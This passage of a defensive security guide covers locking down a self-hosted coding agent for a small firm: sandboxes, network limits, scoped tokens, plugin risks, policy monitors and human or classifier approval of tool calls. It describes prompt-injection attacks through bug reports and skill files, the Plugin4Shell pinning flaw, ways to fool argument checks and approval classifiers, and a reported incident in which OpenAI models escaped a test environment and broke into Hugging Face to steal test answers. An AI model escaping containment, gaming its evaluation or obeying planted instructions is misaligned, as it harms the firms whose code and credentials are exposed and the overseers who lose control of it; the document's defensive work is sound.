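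Qwen Code's *Sandbox* describes two kinds of sandbox. On a Mac, the default profile blocks writes outside the project but allows network access and most other operations. A hijacked agent could probably still read a login key and send it out. The container option isolates the agent better, but it gives the agent access to the user's Qwen Code settings folder so that the login carries over between runs. If the firm uses a hosted model, an attacker could copy that login and run up the firm's bill.

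Once someone turns it on, OpenClaw's sandbox by default has no network, a read-only system disk and no access to the agent's usual workspace, according to *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. A coding agent can do little under those conditions. Even the sample command that installs git wouldn't work, since it needs a network connection, a writable disk and administrator rights. The firm would have to build a container image with its tools already installed and then give the agent access to the code.

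For the invoicing firm, the simplest approach is to run the whole harness inside a virtual machine, which also confines file tools, hooks and plugins. A container uses less memory but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so the agent could escape through a kernel flaw.

A developer soon notices when a sandbox is too tight, because commands are missing or fail with "Operation not permitted". Qwen Code's troubleshooting advice for that error on a Mac is to try a more permissive profile. If the agent reads bug reports from strangers, the developer should find out what it was trying to open before loosening the profile.

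A sandbox that has been configured but left switched off produces no error. OpenClaw's audit command checks for this case. With any harness, users can quickly test the sandbox by putting a dummy file outside the project, telling the agent to read it, and confirming that the attempt fails.

The firm should also delete the machine after each bug fix. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes attacks that begin with planted text, lead to a tool call and then persist in the agent's saved state. OpenClaw's sandbox keeps one container per agent by default, so a script left in one session is still there in the next. A fresh machine takes some time to start and doesn't have the old one's cached files.

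### File paths

The agent needs little beyond the project folder. Docker's sandboxes, which are virtual machines, can share that folder in two ways. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's working copy in place. With the clone option, it has read-only access to her copy and makes its changes in a private one. She then has to bring the changes across, but she can read them before they are applied to her own files.

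Harnesses have their own path rules. In OpenCode, a short rule makes the agent ask before it opens anything outside the project. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a broad "allow" at the bottom of the list overrides the stricter rules above it. For shell commands, OpenCode scans the text for folder names and refuses commands it can't analyse, but it describes this folder detection as best-effort. If the agent writes and runs a Python script that opens a file, the file's path never appears in the command, so the scan misses it. Path rules are good at catching mistakes by the file tools, but only the sandbox can stop a script that bypasses those rules.

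Some files inside the project are sensitive too, because they determine what runs later. These include AGENTS.md, the harness's settings, build scripts and the workflow files for automated tests. An agent that can edit its own settings might loosen the rules for its next session. OpenCode lets a firm put absolute prohibitions in a global policy, which overrides anything in the repository. Protecting these files also stops the agent from fixing bugs in the build setup, because its edits will be rejected. If the firm forgets to protect one, the only sign that the agent has changed it may be an extra line in a long list of changes.

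### The outbound network

Without a network connection, the agent can't download the stranger's package or send him a key. Blocking network access would also have stopped the attack in the 0DIN demonstration, in which a harmless-looking setup command fetched malicious code from the attacker's domain. The invoicing firm's agent needs to reach its model server, which is in the office. If the project's packages were already on the agent's machine, it could do most bug fixes with no other connection.

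Blocking network access prevents the agent from searching the web, reading online documentation or running tests that call live services. Blocked connections usually show up as timeouts and failed installations, and an agent may waste many steps trying to get around them. The harness's own web tools need a matching rule because they may run outside the sandbox that limits the shell.

Many teams will prefer an allow-list of approved sites. Qwen Code can send all traffic from its sandbox through a proxy, a program that forwards permitted requests and refuses others. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes the default allow-list in NemoClaw, the company's add-on for OpenClaw. The list includes GitHub, the npm package registry, Telegram and a few other sites, and an operator has to approve any others.

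This list would stop a script from contacting an unknown server, but it includes GitHub, npm and Telegram, which accept uploads from anyone with an account. An attacker could include his own GitHub token in the planted text and have the agent upload the firm's code to his repository. A filter that checks only the site's name couldn't distinguish this from ordinary work. The proxy would have to check which account and repository each request uses, or the firm could drop these sites from the list.

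### Credentials

A developer's GitHub login typically opens every repository she works on. The agent should have a separate token that covers one repository and expires soon. OpenClaw's cloud workers, for example, which run coding sessions on temporary machines, get credentials that expire after ten minutes and have no standing GitHub login. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but ten minutes is long enough for an attack that runs during the session.

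A proxy can keep the token away from the agent. In Docker's design, a program on the host adds the token to outgoing requests, so it never enters the sandbox and an attacker can't copy it there. But a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy, which becomes a confused deputy when it authenticates them with the firm's authority.

The proxy therefore has to check what each request would do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks that the agent is pushing only to its assigned branch before attaching the GitHub token. The firm should also protect its main branch on GitHub, because a token that can push to a new branch can generally also push to an unprotected main branch.

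Automated tests can bypass these limits. Many repositories run their tests on GitHub's servers whenever someone pushes a branch. Red Hat (2026) warns that these runs can often access a token with write permission, deployment keys or cloud secrets. A hijacked agent could add a test that sends those secrets to an attacker, and GitHub would run it outside the firm's sandbox. The firm should run tests on the agent's branches without secrets, even though tests that need them must then wait until a colleague has reviewed the code.

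The firm has to test whether the agent's token has too many rights, because excess rights don't cause a clear error the way missing ones do when the agent tries to push. The developer can use the token to try to push to the main branch and to open another repository, and both attempts should fail.

### Tools and plugins

Each tool gives a hijacked agent another way to act. For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends blocking the tools that manage OpenClaw itself, schedule jobs, and start or message other agent sessions. A scheduled job would keep running after the original task ended.

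Helper agents can also get round a rule. In OpenCode, a custom helper has its own permissions, which can be broader than those of the agent that started it. If a firm forbids its main agent to push, a helper could still do so. The global policy prevents this because it applies after all the other rules.

Plugins are riskier still, since they can bring their own scripts, instructions and connections to outside services. Red Hat points out that Claude Code's plugins run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. The user agrees only to install the plugin, but its instructions can then invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a server. OpenClaw also runs plugins inside its main process and tells users to treat them as trusted code.

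A plugin doesn't need program code to be dangerous. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports on an August 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks worked about 96% of the time in Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time in Qwen Code. The difference could come from the models or from the harnesses. Either way, these rates are far too high for a firm to install skills from strangers and rely on the model to refuse attacks.

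Plugin marketplaces try to solve this by pinning. A reviewer checks one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security disclosed a flaw in this system, Plugin4Shell, that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the tools requested the pinned version but never checked what they received. Git allows branch names that look like commit hashes, and when a branch and a commit match the same name, it uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put malicious code in a branch named after the approved hash. The tool would install that code and report that everything matched, without the user clicking anything.

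Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote on 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google planned none because it was retiring Gemini CLI. The fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one.

The invoicing firm can start without plugins. If it needs one, a developer can read the code and keep a copy in the firm's own repository, where the original author can't change it. The firm then has to apply security fixes itself.

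### Checking each tool call

A policy monitor is ordinary code that checks each tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. OpenCode's permission rules are a simple example. The best evidence on how strict such rules need to be comes from a comparison that Aljumaily and colleagues published in November 2026.

The researchers built 13 small tasks with 12 imitation tools, including email, files, a database, a shell and industrial controls. In each task, a tool's output contained a planted instruction. They compared four monitors. The loosest checks only whether the task may use the tool. The next also checks the arguments, for example whether an email address belongs to the company, but an attacker can get past it with a lookalike domain or a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. A hardened version first converts arguments to a standard form, which blocks most of these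 tricks.

The strictest monitor ties permissions to the task. If the user asks the agent to email a report to one colleague, the agent can email only that colleague. Another rule keeps confidential data from being sent out.

The researchers wrote 33 variants of their attacks that would cause harm if not stopped, and counted how many each monitor would let through. They also ran the tasks with two real open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack runs for each pairing of model and monitor.

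| Monitor | Attack variants let through, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%, but the monitor stopped nearly all of the attacks. The 14 that got through, two with the smaller model and twelve with the larger, all belonged to one task. The user had asked for a status report, and the planted text made the agent write a false one. The agent had permission to write the report, and the monitor could not detect that its contents were wrong.

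Simple and hardened checks did equally well with the real models, despite the large gap between them in the first column. The planted texts in those runs were fixed and contained none of the disguised addresses and paths that only hardened checks catch. A real attacker blocked by a simple check can keep trying different disguises.

The strict monitor didn't make the agents less useful. The larger model finished 99% of ordinary tasks with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the monitor blocked unauthorised calls that the model had been making by mistake.

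There are good reasons not to expect such results elsewhere. The researchers used the monitor's list of permitted actions to decide what counted as an attack, so its near-perfect score on most tasks was partly a result of the test's design. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge this. They also wrote all 13 tasks themselves, tested only two small, old models, and used attacks that didn't adapt to the defences. Spotlighting combined with a detector protected the larger model better than the monitor did, stopping every attack. The detector asked the same model to classify incoming text. Adaptive attackers have beaten similar filters, but they can't change a monitor's rules through the text they write.

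Bug fixing is also a poor fit for rules this strict. A request like "fix issue 412" doesn't say which files to edit or which commands to run, whereas "email this report to Dana" names both the action and the recipient. A list of permitted commands gives limited protection. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that if a user permits the Python interpreter without restricting its arguments, the agent can run any Python code. OpenClaw has a stricter check for code typed directly into a command, but it is off by default. Even with it on, an agent that can edit a test file and run the test suite can run any code.

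In a coding harness, the monitor should control the few actions with predictable arguments, such as pushing to a branch, installing a package or calling an outside service. The sandbox has to contain everything run in the shell.

### Human review in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated human review of some of the calls. No people took part, and the results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, including that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls and that this rate falls as requests pile up. The simulated attacker controls the model completely and tries every attack in a library. The simulation scores harm from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file, 8 for running a shell command and 10 for sending out confidential data.

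| Simulated setup | Runs with a severe action (8 or more) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task-bound monitor alone | 0% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, plus review after the agent reads untrusted text | 0% | 0.26 |
| The same, with at most one request per task | 0% | 0.04 |
| Review alone | 100% | 10.00 |
| Review alone, at most two requests per task | 37% | 4.40 |
| Review alone, at most one request per task | 17% | 2.25 |

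Review without a monitor failed because the attacker could keep asking. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten harmful requests gets through, and reviewer fatigue raises that chance. An approval budget limits the number of attempts by automatically refusing requests once the agent has used up its allowance. With review alone, a budget of one request lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

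Reviewing only the most dangerous calls added no protection, because the strict monitor had already blocked them. Review helped with permitted actions such as writing a report, where a person might notice that the contents are false. In the simulation, only 40% of ordinary tasks involved untrusted text. The invoicing firm's agent reads a stranger's bug report every time, so under the same rule the developer would have to review nearly every edit. She would do better to review the finished change once.

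### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Some designs go beyond checking individual calls and prevent untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, works out the steps from the user's request alone. Text the agent reads while carrying out those steps can supply values, such as a date or an address, but can't add new steps. The system also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool uses it. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

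FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels data by whether it is confidential and whether it comes from a trusted source, and fixed rules then determine which tools may use it. With FIDES, the firm could stop the agent from installing any package whose name comes from a bug report, however reasonable the report sounds. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, lets a deployer write detailed rules about which tool calls an agent may make. It is the closest of these designs to an ordinary policy monitor.

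A small open-weight model may struggle with CaMeL's approach, because it has to write a correct plan before seeing any of the data. The Qwen2.5 results are only indirect evidence of this, because the tasks took one to three steps and neither model had to plan in advance. The 7B model had no trouble with simple tasks behind a strict monitor, while the 1.5B model failed half of them even with no monitor and no attack. A firm that wants to try CaMeL should first measure how many ordinary tasks its own model completes with it. FIDES and Progent enforce their rules in ordinary code, so the protection depends less on the model's skill, although a weak model may handle blocked calls badly.

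The larger problem for the invoicing firm is that a bug report has to influence the plan. The agent has to read the report before it can choose which files to open, and each test result affects the next step. CaMeL suits jobs with predictable steps, such as sorting new issues by topic. For bug fixing, the firm can apply part of the idea by having a fixed script fetch the report and publish the result, so that the agent controls only the work in between.

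### Permissions for the invoicing firm

The table applies all this to the firm's OpenCode agent and the Qwen model on its office server.

| Resource | What the agent may do | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and account | Use a new virtual machine for each issue, with no personal logins and with limits on memory and running time | Start-up time and cached files |
| Project code | Read and edit a private clone | A script has to bring the changes back |
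| AGENTS.md, harness settings, build scripts and test workflows | Read only | The agent can't fix the build setup |
| Files outside the project | Nothing | It can't consult the firm's other projects |
| Shell | Run any command inside the virtual machine, without administrator rights | It can't install system tools |
| Network | Reach the model server only | No web search, online documentation or live services |
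| Packages | Use those already installed | A person has to add new ones |
| GitHub | Nothing; a script outside the machine fetches the issue and opens the pull request | The agent can't read linked issues or post questions |
| Main branch and releases | Nothing; a colleague has to approve each merge | Fixes take longer to reach customers |
| Automated tests on GitHub | Have its branch tested without secrets | Some tests wait until after review |
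| Customer data and live systems | Nothing; it works with invented invoices | Bugs that appear only with real data need a person |
| Plugins, outside tools and helper agents | Nothing at first | Some convenience |

The script outside the virtual machine holds the only GitHub token, which covers one repository. The script should also reject any change to the protected files, because a hijacked agent with a shell might manage to edit its own copies of them. It must never run code from the agent's clone, since that code could read the token.

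This takes more work than starting OpenCode on a laptop, perhaps a few days for someone who knows containers. A firm that can't spare the time should begin with the separate machine and the network limit, which together would block the tax-rate attack. It should loosen a rule only after a real bug has shown the need, and only for that purpose.

### What an attacker could still do

The stranger can still try to get bad code into the product. His report could lead the agent to fix the tax bug and, in the same change, weaken the check that stops one customer from opening another's invoices. The agent has permission to edit that file, just as the Qwen models had permission to write the status report. It can also edit the tests so they pass. The firm then depends on the colleague who reviews the pull request.

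Bad code can also leak data after it is released. A changed invoice template might load a tiny image from the attacker's server and include the customer's name in the image's address. Nothing would leave the virtual machine while the agent worked, but once the firm released the change, each invoice would send the attacker that customer's name.

If the reviewer tests the fix by running the agent's branch on her laptop, any hidden code runs outside the sandbox with her permissions. She should test it on another disposable machine instead. She also shouldn't rely on the pull request's description, because the hijacked agent writes it.

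The barriers can have flaws, as Plugin4Shell showed for pinned plugins, so the firm has to keep its virtual machine software and the script up to date. An attacker can also waste the firm's time by filing convincing reports of bugs that don't exist. Each report would occupy the agent until it reached its time limit, and a colleague would then have to read any changes the agent had made.

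## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The invoicing firm's agent can do almost anything inside its virtual machine but almost nothing outside it. A person must still approve a few actions each time, such as adding a package or merging a fix into the main branch. A developer who runs an agent on her own laptop has far more approval decisions to make, because any command there could do lasting damage.

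### Four approval modes

| Mode | When the work stops | What the approver receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Before every command and file edit | The command or the edit |
| Ask by category | Before chosen kinds of action, such as leaving the sandbox | The same, but less often |
| Let a classifier decide | Rarely, usually after repeated blocks | The classifier gets the proposed action and some of the conversation; the person gets only the cases it can't settle |
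| Never ask | Never | Nothing until the work is finished |

Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. Many harnesses also have an "always allow" option, which reduces interruptions but turns a decision about one command into a standing rule.

Claude Code's classifier is the best documented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads run without a check because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project run without one because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff,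 the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and the text that tools return, which might contain planted instructions. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

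*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses a separate reviewer agent that handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The sandbox itself stays the same. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven of them, and Codex found a safer route in four of those cases, so only three reached a person.

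Claude Code used to ask for approval before most actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on three of its plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in figures it gave in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done another way.

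For a coding study described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its classifier. Still, the result is far from the 90% that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed for a fresh reviewer in their simulation, and it makes human approval look much weaker.

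Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some users instead write rules that allow a broad range of commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything.

People become more willing to let the agent run as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it instead of approving each action. That is plausible,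 but a user who interrupts the agent after it has sent out a key can't undo the leak.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower.

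Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to rule out chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. A warning email to staff is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

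Reducing the number of approval prompts looks more promising. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut them by 84% because commands could run inside the sandbox without approval.

The usage figures all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose staff and customers mostly run those companies' closed models. Even in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 79% of respondents used Claude Code. The findings about attention should also apply to open-weight models, because a developer who answers OpenCode's prompts reads the same kind of line and gets tired in the same way. The acceptance rate may differ, because a model that proposes more bad commands gives its user more reason to refuse, which could keep her alert or tire her sooner. How many prompts a sandbox removes depends mainly on its settings and the kind of work, so the firm should count its own prompts.

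### Using a classifier with another model

A firm that points Claude Code at its own vLLM server, or builds a similar check into OpenCode, can't assume that it will get the same results as Anthropic. Anthropic tuned its classifier on examples of its own models overstepping their instructions. In a test on 52 real cases, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Other models may overstep in different ways, and nobody knows how many of those cases the classifier would miss.

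The amount of harm also depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If one in 10,000 proposed actions is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, about 0.17 get through per 10,000 proposed. If another model proposes dangerous actions ten times as often, about 1.7 get through, even if the classifier works just as well.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller but still large gap between two models on a benchmark of 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm. Without any approval step, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. The researchers then ran Claude Code's auto mode with GLM as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. This setup caused harm in 14.8% of tasks, only a little better than GLM with no approval step. A firm can therefore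 install the same mechanism and get little protection, but the researchers didn't run the tasks with Anthropic's models in both roles, so they couldn't measure how much difference replacing those models made.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is Anthropic's most impressive result, but it is the least useful for predicting the effect of replacing Claude with another model. Even without auto mode or other added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test gives little evidence of how much a classifier would help a model that is easy to hijack. In the OpenClaw tests described earlier, the added approval layer helped Claude far more than it helped DeepSeek.

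A session that uses a local model would presumably also lose Claude Code's check for planted instructions in incoming text, because that check runs on Anthropic's servers. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, but another model might try the same action with a different command.

The firm could use a downloadable guard model as its classifier, but Wu, Chen and colleagues got poor results from these too. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 18.6% of tasks ended in harm, and with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, 16.0% did. In a separate set of tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, Qwen3Guard blocked nothing. Before relying on any classifier, the firm should test it on ordinary commands from its own agent, mixed with some harmful ones, and count the misses and false alarms.

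### When a repository misleads the approver

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, reported that the contents of a repository could cause automatic approval in both Claude Code and Codex to wrongly let an attacker's code run without asking the user. The researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, developed the attack on one Anthropic model, and it worked without changes on two others and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They didn't test open-weight models, but the attack could well work on those too, because it transferred so easily between the two companies' models.

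AI Now told both companies about the attack. Neither its report nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* includes a reply from them. OpenAI had already acknowledged in April that its testers could mislead the reviewer, and said it didn't expect such systems to give firm guarantees. In an August post that doesn't mention AI Now's attack, Anthropic reported that changes made after outside testing had cut its classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

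AI Now concludes that an agent able to run arbitrary code shouldn't read untrusted data at all, and doubts that human approval would help, since people stop paying attention. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, interviewed by Infosecurity Magazine, agrees that the weakness is built into how these systems handle language but thinks they can still be used for defence. He blames setups that combine untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems in one process, protected only by a classifier. His view suits the invoicing firm better because its agent has to read strangers' bug reports. A wrong approval can do little harm in a virtual machine with no login keys or internet access.

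### What an approval request should show

An approver cannot always tell what a command will do by reading it. For example, the same command to clear out old build files and rebuild the project could delete a folder of temporary files in one repository and the source code in another, where someone has altered the build script.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Another category, with 80 reports, involved users who had turned the prompts off.

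Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that shows the approver what a command actually does. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, cuts off the network and runs the command. It writes a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it attempted. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

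The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, each paired with a safe task that used the same command. Without the report, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe commands, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. When the model was asked to predict the effects instead of being given the report, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe commands. Running the command first added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

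A malicious script could evade Caper by behaving well during the trial run and doing its damage later, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. They also used a model, not a person, as the approver. But Caper's typical report is under a kilobyte, short enough for a person to read, and developers seem to look more closely when they have something concrete to check. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets.

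An approval request should also show where the idea for the action came from. Anthropic's classifier can't do this because it never receives the text that tools return. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't determine whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up. The invoicing firm's harness could search the conversation for where a package name first appears. A name from a stranger's bug report deserves more suspicion than one from the project's own files.

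The approver also needs to know whether the step can be undone. Claude Code now gives its classifier the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination is public before a push. A human approver needs the same information. Salerno and colleagues add that a developer should be able to reject either a single action or the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't come back with a slightly different version of the same request.

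For the tax-rate report, a useful approval request might read: "Install a package the project doesn't already use. Its name comes from issue 412, which an outside account posted. The package runs its own code during installation, and any data it sends out can't be recalled." A tired developer might still approve this, but she would have to ignore much more information than with a one-line install command.

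### An approval table for the invoicing firm

The firm can sort actions by how hard they are to reverse and how far their effects reach.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | How far does it reach? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code, edit the private clone, run tests | Yes, by deleting the virtual machine | The virtual machine | Nobody; it runs freely |
| Install a package the project already uses | Yes | The virtual machine | Nobody, if the approved version is already on the machine |
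| Open a pull request | Mostly; colleagues may already have read or run the code | The firm's repository | The outside script, using fixed checks |
| Add a new dependency | Partly; its code may already have run | Developers' machines, later customers | A developer reviews its source, version and purpose |
| Change build scripts, test workflows or AGENTS.md | Yes, but later runs may already have used the change | Every later run | A developer makes the change herself |
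| Push or merge to the main branch | Yes, until the next release | The whole team, later customers | A named colleague who didn't assign the task |
| Release the product or change customer data | Often not | Customers | A named person does it; the agent has no access |

Anthropic's default rules make some of the same distinctions. Auto mode lets the agent install packages the project already lists and push to its working branch, but blocks direct pushes to the main branch.

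Changes to the main branch need a named approver because, if anyone can approve a request, the person who wants the fix most tends to do it. In a firm of a dozen people, that would usually be the developer who gave the agent the task. The firm should also name a deputy, or people will look for a way round the rule whenever the approver is on holiday.

### How many prompts a day

Suppose the agent works on five bugs a day and makes 100 tool calls for each. Half the calls read or search files, and the other half edit files or run commands.

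If the harness requires approval for every edit and command, the developer gets 250 prompts a day, or about one every two minutes over eight hours. Answering them takes about 40 minutes at ten seconds each. She would pass 50 prompts in just over an hour and a half. After that many, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

Under the approval table, each fix needs one decision about merging. If one fix in ten also needs a new package, the firm makes five or six decisions a day.

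A firm that uses an ordinary sandbox and has a person approve actions that cross its boundary would fall in between. Anthropic's 84% reduction would leave 40 prompts a day, and OpenAI's ratio of 720 in 10,000 would give 36. These figures are close partly by chance, because the first depends on assuming that half of the calls need approval.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less work. If each merge takes 15 minutes to review, five take 75 minutes, longer than clicking through all 250 prompts. But the firm needs those reviews under either setting, because approving commands one by one doesn't show whether the finished code is safe. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. If the invoicing firm's agent started fixing 20 bugs a day, the reviews would take five hours, and the firm would do better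 to limit fixes than to let the reviewer rush.

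## Logging, monitoring and stopping an agent that no provider watches

The invoicing firm's agent makes about 500 tool calls a day, and the firm's approval table requires only five or six decisions a day from the firm. Nobody looks at most of the calls as they happen. If the firm used a closed model, the provider would handle all of that traffic and might notice misuse. Because the firm runs the model on its own server, it has to monitor the agent itself.

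### What a closed-model provider can do

According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, companies that sell access to closed models have security and fraud teams, limit customers' request rates, look for signs of abuse and close accounts that break the rules, including those used for state-sponsored campaigns. They can also update their filters or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

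A provider can also compare activity across customers. If a stranger posts the tax-rate report on 300 projects' issue trackers, the provider could notice hundreds of agents trying to install the same unknown package, while the invoicing firm would see only one attempt, by its own agent.

Hugging Face found that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems in July 2026. The company's staff first tried to sort through the record of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events, using frontier models from commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the record from leaving the company.

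The intruder was a set of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the incident happened during a model evaluation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says the models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment, found a machine with an internet connection and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test.

According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already revoked. The delay occurred even though OpenAI controlled the models and the network they started from. This happened in a research environment, so it is weak evidence of how closely OpenAI watches paying customers. But customers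 shouldn't assume that a provider notices everything it could see.

### What ends when the firm hosts the model

When the invoicing firm runs the model on its own server, no provider compares its traffic with that of other customers, and the firm can't make that comparison from its own traffic alone. It can replace the provider's other controls on a small scale by filtering requests, keeping logs and switching off the server.

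A third-party host can take over more of the provider's work by filtering requests, closing accounts and looking for the same suspicious package across its customers. The firm should ask which of these the host does. A host that promises to keep no logs protects its customers' privacy, but it can't check earlier requests when someone discovers an attack.

### What the publisher can still influence

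Once people have downloaded a model, its publisher can influence its use only through what is already in the weights, the licence terms and later versions. The publisher's actions before release therefore matter far more than they would for a closed model.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models in the comparison reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

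The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was built with a way through, so a real network could be much harder to attack.

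Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. So for someone without special access, the practical gap is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

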